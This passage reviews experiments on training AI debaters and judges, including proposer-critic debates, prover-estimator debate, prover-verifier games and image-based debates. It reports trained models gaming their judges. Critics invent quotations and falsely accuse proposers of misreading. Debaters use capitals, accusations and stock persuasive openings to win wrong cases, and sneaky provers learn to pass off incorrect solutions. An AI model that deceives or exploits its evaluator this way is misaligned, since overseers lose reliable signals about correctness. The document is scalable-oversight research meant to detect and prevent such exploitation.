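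Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and all three prevented the collapse. The critic often pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but the limits didn't make it honest, and it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. At 150 words it became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues also warn that a word limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

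Part of the critic's advantage comes from moving second. It can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer must write one that withstands any attack. Kenton and colleagues consider this partly desirable because it forces the proposer to be very convincing. After training, they would keep only the proposer's first answer, so they would accept a critic that lies as long as the proposer learns to answer correctly. They worry that the critic may use tricks instead of useful criticism.

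They also tested a weaker judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Critics then began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Letting the proposer reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge and no reply. However, the proposer also used capital letters and accusations in its replies to win.

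With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. Elasky and colleagues tested debate without training and also found that rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdicts. Most of the benefit in their tests came from the critic's opening position. A reply therefore seems most useful when the judge is too weak to check the critic's claims itself.

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws and, separately, training the proposer against a frozen critic. Both changes did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. Draws could have made the game general-sum, but they do not report what reward a draw gave. The result with frozen critics suggests that a critic has to adapt as the proposer learns, although these critics may also have differed from the trained ones in other ways.

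In a separate test, critics were trained on a frozen proposer's solutions, with rewards based on the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could therefore recognize many mistakes but struggled to convince the judge. Rewarding correct verdicts would remove the critic's incentive to attack correct solutions, but this test shows that such a reward may be hard to learn from even when the correct answers are available.

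### Selecting arguments instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied similar debates in 2026 without changing any model's weights. As a substitute for self-play training that needs less compute, it generated many solutions and critiques and selected the ones that did best with a fixed judge. In its main tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each solution was correct after reading each critique. The proposer scored better when this probability was high and the critic when it was low, so the payoffs were constant-sum. There was no KL, length or format penalty.

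The selection works by drawing n items at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeping the best. If the items are ranked from 1 for the worst to N for the best, the probability of selecting the item with rank k is

(k/N)^n − [(k − 1)/N]^n.

With N = 50 and n = 10, this method selects the top item only 18% of the time. Arcadia Alignment first selected critiques of each solution, then selected solutions according to how well they survived them. This let it vary n separately for the two debaters, which is difficult in ordinary self-play training.

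For example, suppose the judge's confidence in a polished but wrong solution is 0.9, 0.9 or 0.3, depending on which of three critiques it sees, and its confidence in a correct solution is 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5. The wrong solution has the higher average, 0.7 to 0.6, but the correct one scores higher against the strongest critique, 0.5 to 0.3. A critic that chooses the strongest critique more often would therefore help the proposer learn to choose the correct solution.

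Stronger critics made little difference when Arcadia Alignment tested them on 28 questions involving programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, selecting the programming solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this, but selecting the strongest critiques gave no significant further improvement on any of the three tasks. In a follow-up analysis, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's confidence over them, which reduces noise. Choosing the harshest critique added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

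The results varied between questions. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming questions, where they were better at finding inputs that broke a faulty program. On one of these, a weak critique left the judge 59% confident in a wrong solution, while a strong critique with a working counterexample reduced this to 0%. On another question, no critic could find a counterexample, and selecting the most persuasive critiques reduced the proposer's accuracy.

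Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. For the proofs, giving the proposer more thinking tokens worked better than debate.

Arcadia Alignment's results may be compatible with Kenton and colleagues' finding that frozen critics did poorly. Picking the best of 20 solutions can't find a strategy the model almost never uses, whereas repeated training updates can gradually make such a strategy common. A fixed critic may work well against a proposer that hasn't had time to learn its weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment also notes that selecting among answers to a single question can't reproduce tricks that spread across all questions, such as the Gemini proposer's imitation of the judge.

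### A debate without opposed rewards

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two debaters whose rewards did not sum to a constant. They used prover-estimator debate, in which the prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these to break down further, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough for a fixed oracle to check. The oracle, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as the judge.

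The estimator's reward for each claim was

−(y − p)²,

where p is its estimate and y is 1 if the oracle finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. If the prover had simply received the opposite amount, the game would have been zero-sum. But the prover was also rewarded for choosing smaller claims that led to correct final answers. Guan and Hou don't give the exact formula for its reward. They trained it with a KL penalty, without reporting the coefficient. The estimator learned directly from the oracle's labels. The two had separate weights but started from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

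Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve reliably. Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's theoretical incentives don't translate into something models can learn by gradient descent.

Their experiment is weak evidence for this because the prover received very little training. In the main run, they updated the prover once every five iterations for at most 100 iterations, or about 20 times, and its KL divergence from the starting model hardly changed. The smaller claims also often had little to do with the original question, and the oracle's verdicts were noisy. Any of these problems could have prevented learning even in a zero-sum game.

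### No clean test of the constant sum

The experiments differ in almost every part of the setup that could affect the debaters' incentives.

| | Arnesen and colleagues | Qwen3 experiment | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Fine-tuned, then frozen | Frozen | Frozen | Fixed | Fixed oracle |
| Rewards | Judge's confidence, p and 1 − p | Zero-sum; values for the three verdicts not reported | Share of votes, r and 1 − r | Judge's probability, p and 1 − p | Not constant-sum; prover's formula not reported |
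| KL penalty | Built into DPO, β = 0.5 with γ = 7 | Not reported | Not reported | None | For the prover; coefficient not reported |
| Other penalties or losses | Supervised loss, weight 0.005 | Not reported | Word limit and format | None | Not reported |
| Weights | Shared | Self-play; sharing not stated | Shared | No training | Separate |
| Opponent | Copy of the current model | Trained at the same time | Trained at the same time | Selected from samples | Trained, with more frequent updates than the prover |

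None of these experiments adds a KL penalty, a shared reward or separate weights to an otherwise identical debate. Comparing one experiment with another can't isolate the effects of these changes either, because the tasks, models and amounts of training also differ.

Arnesen and colleagues' comparison of reward formulas comes closest to a controlled test. The sum of the two debaters' rewards varies under the log formula but not under the log-odds formula, yet models trained on either were about equally good at winning debates. However, they compared the models after only one round of training and did not report how each formula affected the judge's accuracy.

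A developer could run a cleaner test by training the same proposer and critic twice, with a word penalty small enough that the critic sometimes incurs it. In one run, only the critic's reward would include the penalty, so the sum of the two rewards would vary. In the other, the proposer would receive the same amount as a bonus, which would restore the constant sum. If the two runs differed consistently across repeated pairs, the difference would come from the bonus.

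The experiments show that opposed rewards are not enough to prevent judge hacking. Critics misled the judge in both mathematics experiments, even though every false rejection lowered the proposer's reward by as much as it raised the critic's. Restoring a constant sum could not have prevented this, because the verdict rewards were already opposed. To expose its opponent's tricks, a debater also needs a chance to reply and a judge that can follow the explanation. The proposer had no chance to reply in the short proposer-critic debates.

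Kenton and colleagues also point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both debaters try as hard as they can to win. The researchers rely on starting with models that are not misaligned enough to collude.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge and proposes using several judges. Developers also need a way to detect exploitation, since a critic could have a high win rate because it finds real mistakes or because it fools the judge. They can include some questions with known answers and track how often the judge rejects correct solutions and accepts wrong ones.

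## Debate experiments in which the judge was trained too

The critics in the mathematics experiments kept fooling judges that were not being trained. Developers who have correct labels can also train the judge, and a few experiments have done this or something close to it. Training the judge removed some of the errors that debaters exploited, but one badly chosen objective left the debaters' answers no better than random guessing.

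### The original image experiment

In a small 2018 image experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge stayed fixed during play. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, and each named a digit. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, which saw nothing else of the image. The debater whose digit got the higher score from the judge won, so the payoffs were constant-sum. A tree search chose each move by testing how the judge would score possible continuations. The debaters therefore had no weights to share and no reference policy to stay close to.

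One debater had to name the correct digit and the other a wrong one. The honest debater succeeded on an image only if it could beat every possible lie.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater succeeds, lie fixed in advance | Honest debater succeeds, lie can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

In the last column, the liar won whenever the judge rated a wrong digit most likely, so it could adapt its lie to the pixels already revealed.

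Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels. They thought that training it together with the debaters would test debate poorly, because joint training requires the correct answer to every question, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. This objection is weaker if the judge learns from questions with known answers and then judges debates about other questions.

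### A successor with a trained judge

In 2026, researchers published a successor in which the judge learned from the debates. They divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. Agent A named a class, such as a digit or a type of clothing, and agent B opposed it. In a two-turn debate, A revealed two cells and then B revealed two. In a four-turn debate, they took turns revealing one cell at a time. The researchers compared both with consultancy, in which A had no opponent and picked all four cells.

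As in 2018, a search picks the agents' moves, so only the judge learns, and there are no KL or length penalties. After each batch of debates, one gradient step makes the judge more likely to give the correct class. The search then finds the best moves against the updated judge.

The researchers argue that this amounts to gradient descent on a single function of the judge's parameters, with no second learner that could cause cycles. But like the leading judges discussed earlier, this one could overshoot, because its gradient ignores changes in the agents' best moves. With thousands of images, nearly every update changes the best moves for some of them. Suppose an update would lower the average loss by 0.001 if the moves stayed the same, but it changes the moves on one image in 200 and raises the loss there by 0.5. The average loss then rises by 0.0015. The researchers saw no instability in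 practice, however.

The most important result is how often A names the correct class, because a developer would use A's answer after training. The table gives this rate for digits and for clothing images altered so that a linear classifier could do no better than chance. The frozen judge had learned only from random cells. The trained judge could see the classes that the agents named. The ranges cover three scoring rules.

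| | Consultancy | Two-turn debate |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, frozen judge | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, trained judge | 94.4% | 93.4–94.1% |
| Altered clothing, frozen judge | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Altered clothing, trained judge | 75.5% | 75.4–76.2% |

Debate beat consultancy by 5 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images when the judge was frozen, but never did meaningfully better when the judge was trained. Four-turn debates then did worse than consultancy, at about 88–89% on digits and 65–68% on clothing, and the researchers found no clear explanation.

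Comparisons between frozen and trained judges are less reliable. The search considered all 58,905 possible sets of four cells against the frozen judge but at most 1,296 against the trained judge, which gave the agents less chance to find misleading sets. The two judges also had different network designs.

To find out why debate helped with the frozen judge, the researchers weakened the agents by making them choose at random among their best few options. Weaker consultants were more accurate. The weakest revealed random cells and named the class the judge favoured on average over all possible selections. It was right 93.5% of the time on digits and 72.5% on the altered clothing, almost as good as debate at full strength. Debate between equally strong agents never beat this averaging method by more than 2.9 percentage points on any set of images.

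So B seems to have helped mainly by stopping A from showing the rare selections that fool the judge. A trained judge learns to discount those selections itself, which would explain why B helped so little in that case.

Random evidence may work unusually well with these images, because a few random cells tend to point towards the correct class, whereas a few random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about its plot. The agents also couldn't explain anything. The researchers let them attach one bit of information to each cell, which the judge could learn to interpret, but the agents mostly used the bits to repeat A's class, and the accuracy of two-turn debates changed by less than half a percentage point.

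### When both agents name the same class

The three scoring rules differ in what B has to do. In the simplest, B is a pure critic that tries to minimize the judge's score for A's class. In the symmetric rule, B also names a class before anyone reveals a cell, and the payoffs are

s(A's class) − s(B's class) for A, and the opposite for B,

where s is the judge's score. B may name the same class as A, as the 2018 rules allowed. The payoff is then zero whichever cells the agents reveal, so neither has any reason to reveal useful ones. B will do this whenever every rival class would lose.

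The effect was obvious when the judge couldn't see which classes the agents had named. In two-turn debates about digits, A named the correct digit 93.8% of the time, but the judge recognized it only 58.4% of the time, slightly less often than with random cells. A judge that could see the named classes didn't have this problem because it could adopt A's answer, which it mostly did, though it gave A a lower score when the cells contradicted A's claim.

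The researchers solve this by making B name its class after all the cells are visible. Suppose the judge's final scores would be 0.5 for A's class, a 3, and 0.3 for an 8. B's best option is then to name 3 as well, for a payoff of 0. But if B can find cells that change the scores to 0.40 for the 3 and 0.45 for the 8, it can name 8 and gain 0.05. This gives B a reason to look for such cells, and A a reason to choose cells that protect against them.

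With this rule, a judge that couldn't see the named classes recognized 87.8% of digits. But A's own answers were right 88.1% of the time, less often than under the symmetric rule. When the judge could see the classes, the two rules worked about equally well. The late choice therefore makes the evidence more informative, but these experiments don't show that it makes A's answers more accurate.

### A judge that learned only whether a claim was correct

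The researchers dropped another design, in which the judge estimated only the probability that A's class was correct. They trained thirteen judges this way, one for consultancy and twelve for versions of debate. In ten of the thirteen runs, A ended up naming the correct class between 9.8% and 10.3% of the time, about chance for ten classes. The other three, all with B as a pure critic, reached at most 20.4%. Meanwhile, the judge's loss fell steadily. Consultancy collapsed too, so the problem was not specific to debate.

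The researchers concluded that a judge should learn exactly what the debate is meant to produce, which in this case is a probability for each class. They did not work out how the collapse happened, but a short calculation suggests a mechanism. If A names classes arbitrarily, 10% of its claims are correct. A judge that gives every claim a probability of 0.1 then has an average loss of

−0.1 · log 0.1 − 0.9 · log 0.9 ≈ 0.33,

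compared with 0.69 for a judge that always answers 0.5. Its loss can therefore halve without it learning anything about images. A then has no reason to name the correct class, as in the earlier example of a judge that disbelieves every claim.

A judge that has to identify the class can't reduce its loss in this way. A's claim doesn't affect which class is correct, and a judge that ignores both the image and the claim has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3.

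This solution requires a short list of possible answers. For open-ended questions, the researchers suggest asking the judge for the probability that each debater's answer is correct. The judge's labels would then depend on the debaters' answers again, so a developer would need to keep enough of both correct and incorrect answers in the training data.

### Training Claude to debate and to judge

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained language-model debaters and their judge at the same time, using two-answer questions about passages that only the debaters could read. The debaters were copies of one fine-tuned Claude 2 model, and each defended one answer. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier struggled to get models to engage with an opponent, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. A program marked which of their quotations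 came from the passage.

Let ℓ_A and ℓ_B be the judge's logits for the two answers, which are scores whose difference equals the log-odds of A's answer. The rewards were

q_A + ℓ_A − ℓ_B for A, and q_B + ℓ_B − ℓ_A for B,

where q is the rating that a separate preference model gave to each argument. They sum to q_A + q_B, which varies. But neither debater saw the other's argument, so for any given judge the game was strategically equivalent to a constant-sum game. Further experiments without the ratings gave similar results. Radhakrishnan doesn't mention a KL penalty.

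The judge also started from a fine-tuned Claude 2. On a fraction of the debates, it received a supervised update towards the correct answer. Every debate had one correct and one incorrect answer regardless of the arguments, so the debaters couldn't make the judge's task trivial by both being wrong.

Radhakrishnan trained the judge on 1,586 questions and tested it on 500 others. For comparison, a second judge was trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments.

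| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Judge that sees only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The gap between the two judges grew from about 6 to 11 percentage points, so the first judge was learning to use the arguments. Each figure has a sampling error of up to about 2 points because there were only 500 questions.

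Most of the improvement probably came from training the judge. Stronger debaters won more debates but did not clearly make the judge more accurate. A judge trained only on arguments from the original debaters would have been a useful control. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger debater was arguing for the correct answer, though less so after training.

In an informal report in the comments under the post, Radhakrishnan also describes a case where training the judge seems to have fixed an error. In early runs with a frozen judge, the debater learned a stock opening for wrong answers, which granted that the correct answer looked right at first glance and then claimed that a closer look favoured the other one. This persuaded the judge, but it was no longer a problem once the judge was trained alongside the debater.

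The post also proposes a way around the objection from Irving and colleagues. A developer would train the judge on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then continue training the debaters on a new task. The post includes no test of this. Because the judge would be frozen, the debaters might find tricks that never came up in its training.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocol defined in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the estimator is the second debater, though it can look like a trained judge because it learns to give probabilities to claims. The judge is a fixed source of human judgment that rules only on the last claim.

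Prover-estimator debate addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks a false claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is false. For example, a debater might claim that a very large number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that each range contains none. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be infeasible. An opponent who has to point to the faulty range will usually lose, even though both debaters know that one exists. Under this protocol, the opponent only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

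A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward if a random draw with this probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities determines whether the current claim would hold.
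4. The prover receives a weight times D times (result of the draw − earlier estimate), where D is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses the same amount.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats. For the last claim, human judgment replaces the random draw.

The payoffs are R for the prover and −R for the estimator, so the game is zero-sum.

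Suppose a claim holds only if two subclaims are both true. One of them is false, but nobody can tell which. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0, then gives a probability of ½ to each of the two cases in which exactly one subclaim is false. The random draw never makes both true, so the prover can't gain by calling the first estimate too low. If the debate moves on to one of the subclaims, the prover doesn't know whether the estimate of ½ is too high or too low, so it gains nothing on average.

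This works only if the estimator assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims. If it instead gave each subclaim a separate probability of ½ and the draws were independent, both would come out true a quarter of the time. The prover could then call the estimate of 0 too low and earn 0.25 times the weight.

The guarantees require that small errors about the subclaims can't greatly change the probability of the claim they support. If errors of up to ε in each subclaim's probability can change it by at most ρε, a truthful prover who can answer all the subclaims has a strategy that earns at least

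1/ρ^(d+1)

on average, where d is the number of times the debate breaks down a claim. (A July 2026 revision corrected an error in how the original paper defined this condition.) With ρ = 4 and d = 2, the guaranteed payoff is only 1/64, or about 0.016, although the reward in the final round can be as large as 1. If errors in the estimates and verdicts gave the payoff a standard deviation of 0.5, a trainer would need about 4,000 debates to distinguish an average of 0.016 from zero by two standard errors.

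### Why the prover and estimator hardly learned

The estimator that Guan and Hou trained had a different objective from the one in the protocol. It minimized the squared error against the oracle's labels. Two cases show how this differs from −R in a final round with a weight of 1:

| | Estimator's loss under the protocol | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 0.7 for a claim the prover knows to be false | 0.7, which the prover gains | 0.49 |
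| Estimate of 0.5 for a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, as far as anyone can tell | 0 on average | 0.25 |

Both objectives favour well-calibrated estimates. But the protocol penalizes the estimator only for errors the prover can predict, and the prover gains exactly what the estimator loses.

Squared error also requires a label for each claim, but the protocol compares most estimates with the estimator's own later estimates. Guan and Hou say that the oracle's verdict on the last claim determines the labels of the claims that led to it. When subclaims strayed from the original claim, a correct verdict on the last one could have produced wrong labels for those above it. Their estimator also assigned probabilities to subclaims, but it was not clearly required to model how the subclaims depend on one another.

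Guan and Hou also say that agents converged to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses. But a prover that has barely changed from its starting model can't have learned a new way to exploit anything.

Small models and noisy rewards are a simpler explanation for the lack of learning than the one Guan and Hou give, a mismatch between incentives and gradient-based training. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's answers stayed close to 0.5 even though it had the whole passage. Always answering 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25. If 60% of claims were true, always answering 0.6 would reduce this only to 0.24. Any substantial improvement would require understanding the passage, which may have been too hard for these models. Testing larger models took a lot of memory and time, with the 8-billion-parameter run needing 200 GB and four days for 120 iterations.

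Guan and Hou applied the theory of leader-follower training by updating the estimator more often than the prover, but frequent updates don't help if the estimator doesn't improve.

Their suggestions for future work would address these problems by first finding claims that an oracle can check reliably, then training the estimator on them, and only then training both sides together. If learning still failed, their case for a mismatch would be much stronger. A version with payoffs of R and −R would also show whether the change in objectives mattered.

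### Provers that never meet

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a judge against opposing provers without holding debates. One large model from the GPT-4 family played both provers, and a smaller model from the same family, the verifier, was the judge. When prompted to be helpful, the large model was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions to school mathematics problems. When prompted to be sneaky, it was rewarded for convincing the verifier with incorrect ones.

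The verifier saw one solution at a time, so neither prover could point out the other's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues consider this closer to consultancy than to debate. The verifier was frozen while the provers trained, so each prover's reward depended only on its own solutions. The game is therefore strategically equivalent to a constant-sum game, but only trivially, because neither prover has any reason to respond to the other.

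At the start of each training round, a new verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. Its training data came from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. This balance prevents the collapse that ruined the image judge, because half of the solutions are correct whatever the current provers do. The verifier is also less of a leader than the theory of leader-follower games assumes, because it learns from past provers and doesn't anticipate how the next ones will respond.

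The provers then trained with a small KL penalty towards their starting model. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem by the same prover. The reward was

- V′ if V′ was positive and the solution suited the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one),
- −V′ if V′ was positive and the solution did not suit the role,
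- −1 if V′ was zero or negative.

This reward puts a lot of weight on being convincing. A helpful prover gets −1 for a correct solution that scores slightly below average, but only −0.4 for an incorrect one that scores 0.4 above average. A reward that put correctness first worked worse, and later verifiers did not consistently become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly adopted different styles, which gave the verifier superficial clues.

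With the main reward, verifiers became more robust over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested them by training new sneaky provers with separate weights. After the first round, when the verifier used a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of these new provers managed to exploit it within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained exploitable until the fourth round after the first. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and one 10,000 times smaller made training unstable.

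The helpful prover's solutions also became more accurate and easier for people to check within 45 seconds. They were still less accurate than those of a prover trained only to be correct, but that prover's solutions became very hard to follow.

The helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, while the sneaky prover was learning to give wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this training interfered with the helpful prover because both provers used the same weights with different prompts. They used separate weights for their attacks on the verifier, partly to make sure that its apparent robustness wasn't a result of this interference.

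Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a weak model on debate data so that it could better supervise a stronger one. This is a form of judge training, but the aim was not to train debaters to win the weak model's verdict.

### Opposed debaters and a learning judge

The experiments combine these parts in different ways. Only some of them involve two opposed debaters and a judge that learns.

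| | 2018 images | 2026 images | Radhakrishnan | Kirchner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Trained on random pixels, then frozen | Learns the correct class from each batch of debates | Learns the correct answer alongside the debaters | New verifier each round, trained to rank correct solutions higher |
| Rewards | Win or loss | Opposed judge scores | Opposed log-odds plus a rating of each argument | Verifier's score, with a sign that depends on the role |
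| KL penalty | None | None | Not mentioned | Small |
| Other penalties | None | None | None reported | −1 for solutions that don't score above average |
| Weights | No trained debaters | No trained debaters | Shared | Shared |
| Opponent | Tree search | Search against the current judge | Copy of the current model | None in the same transcript |

Among the language-model experiments in the table, only Radhakrishnan's trained two opposed debaters together with their judge. Its debaters never replied to each other, so it couldn't test whether a judge can keep up with critics who adapt to a particular answer. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weakened judge would be a good one to extend, because the critics learned to invent quotations and the correct answers were available. A developer could repeat it with one judge frozen and another trained on the correct answers, then compare how often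 each rejects correct solutions.
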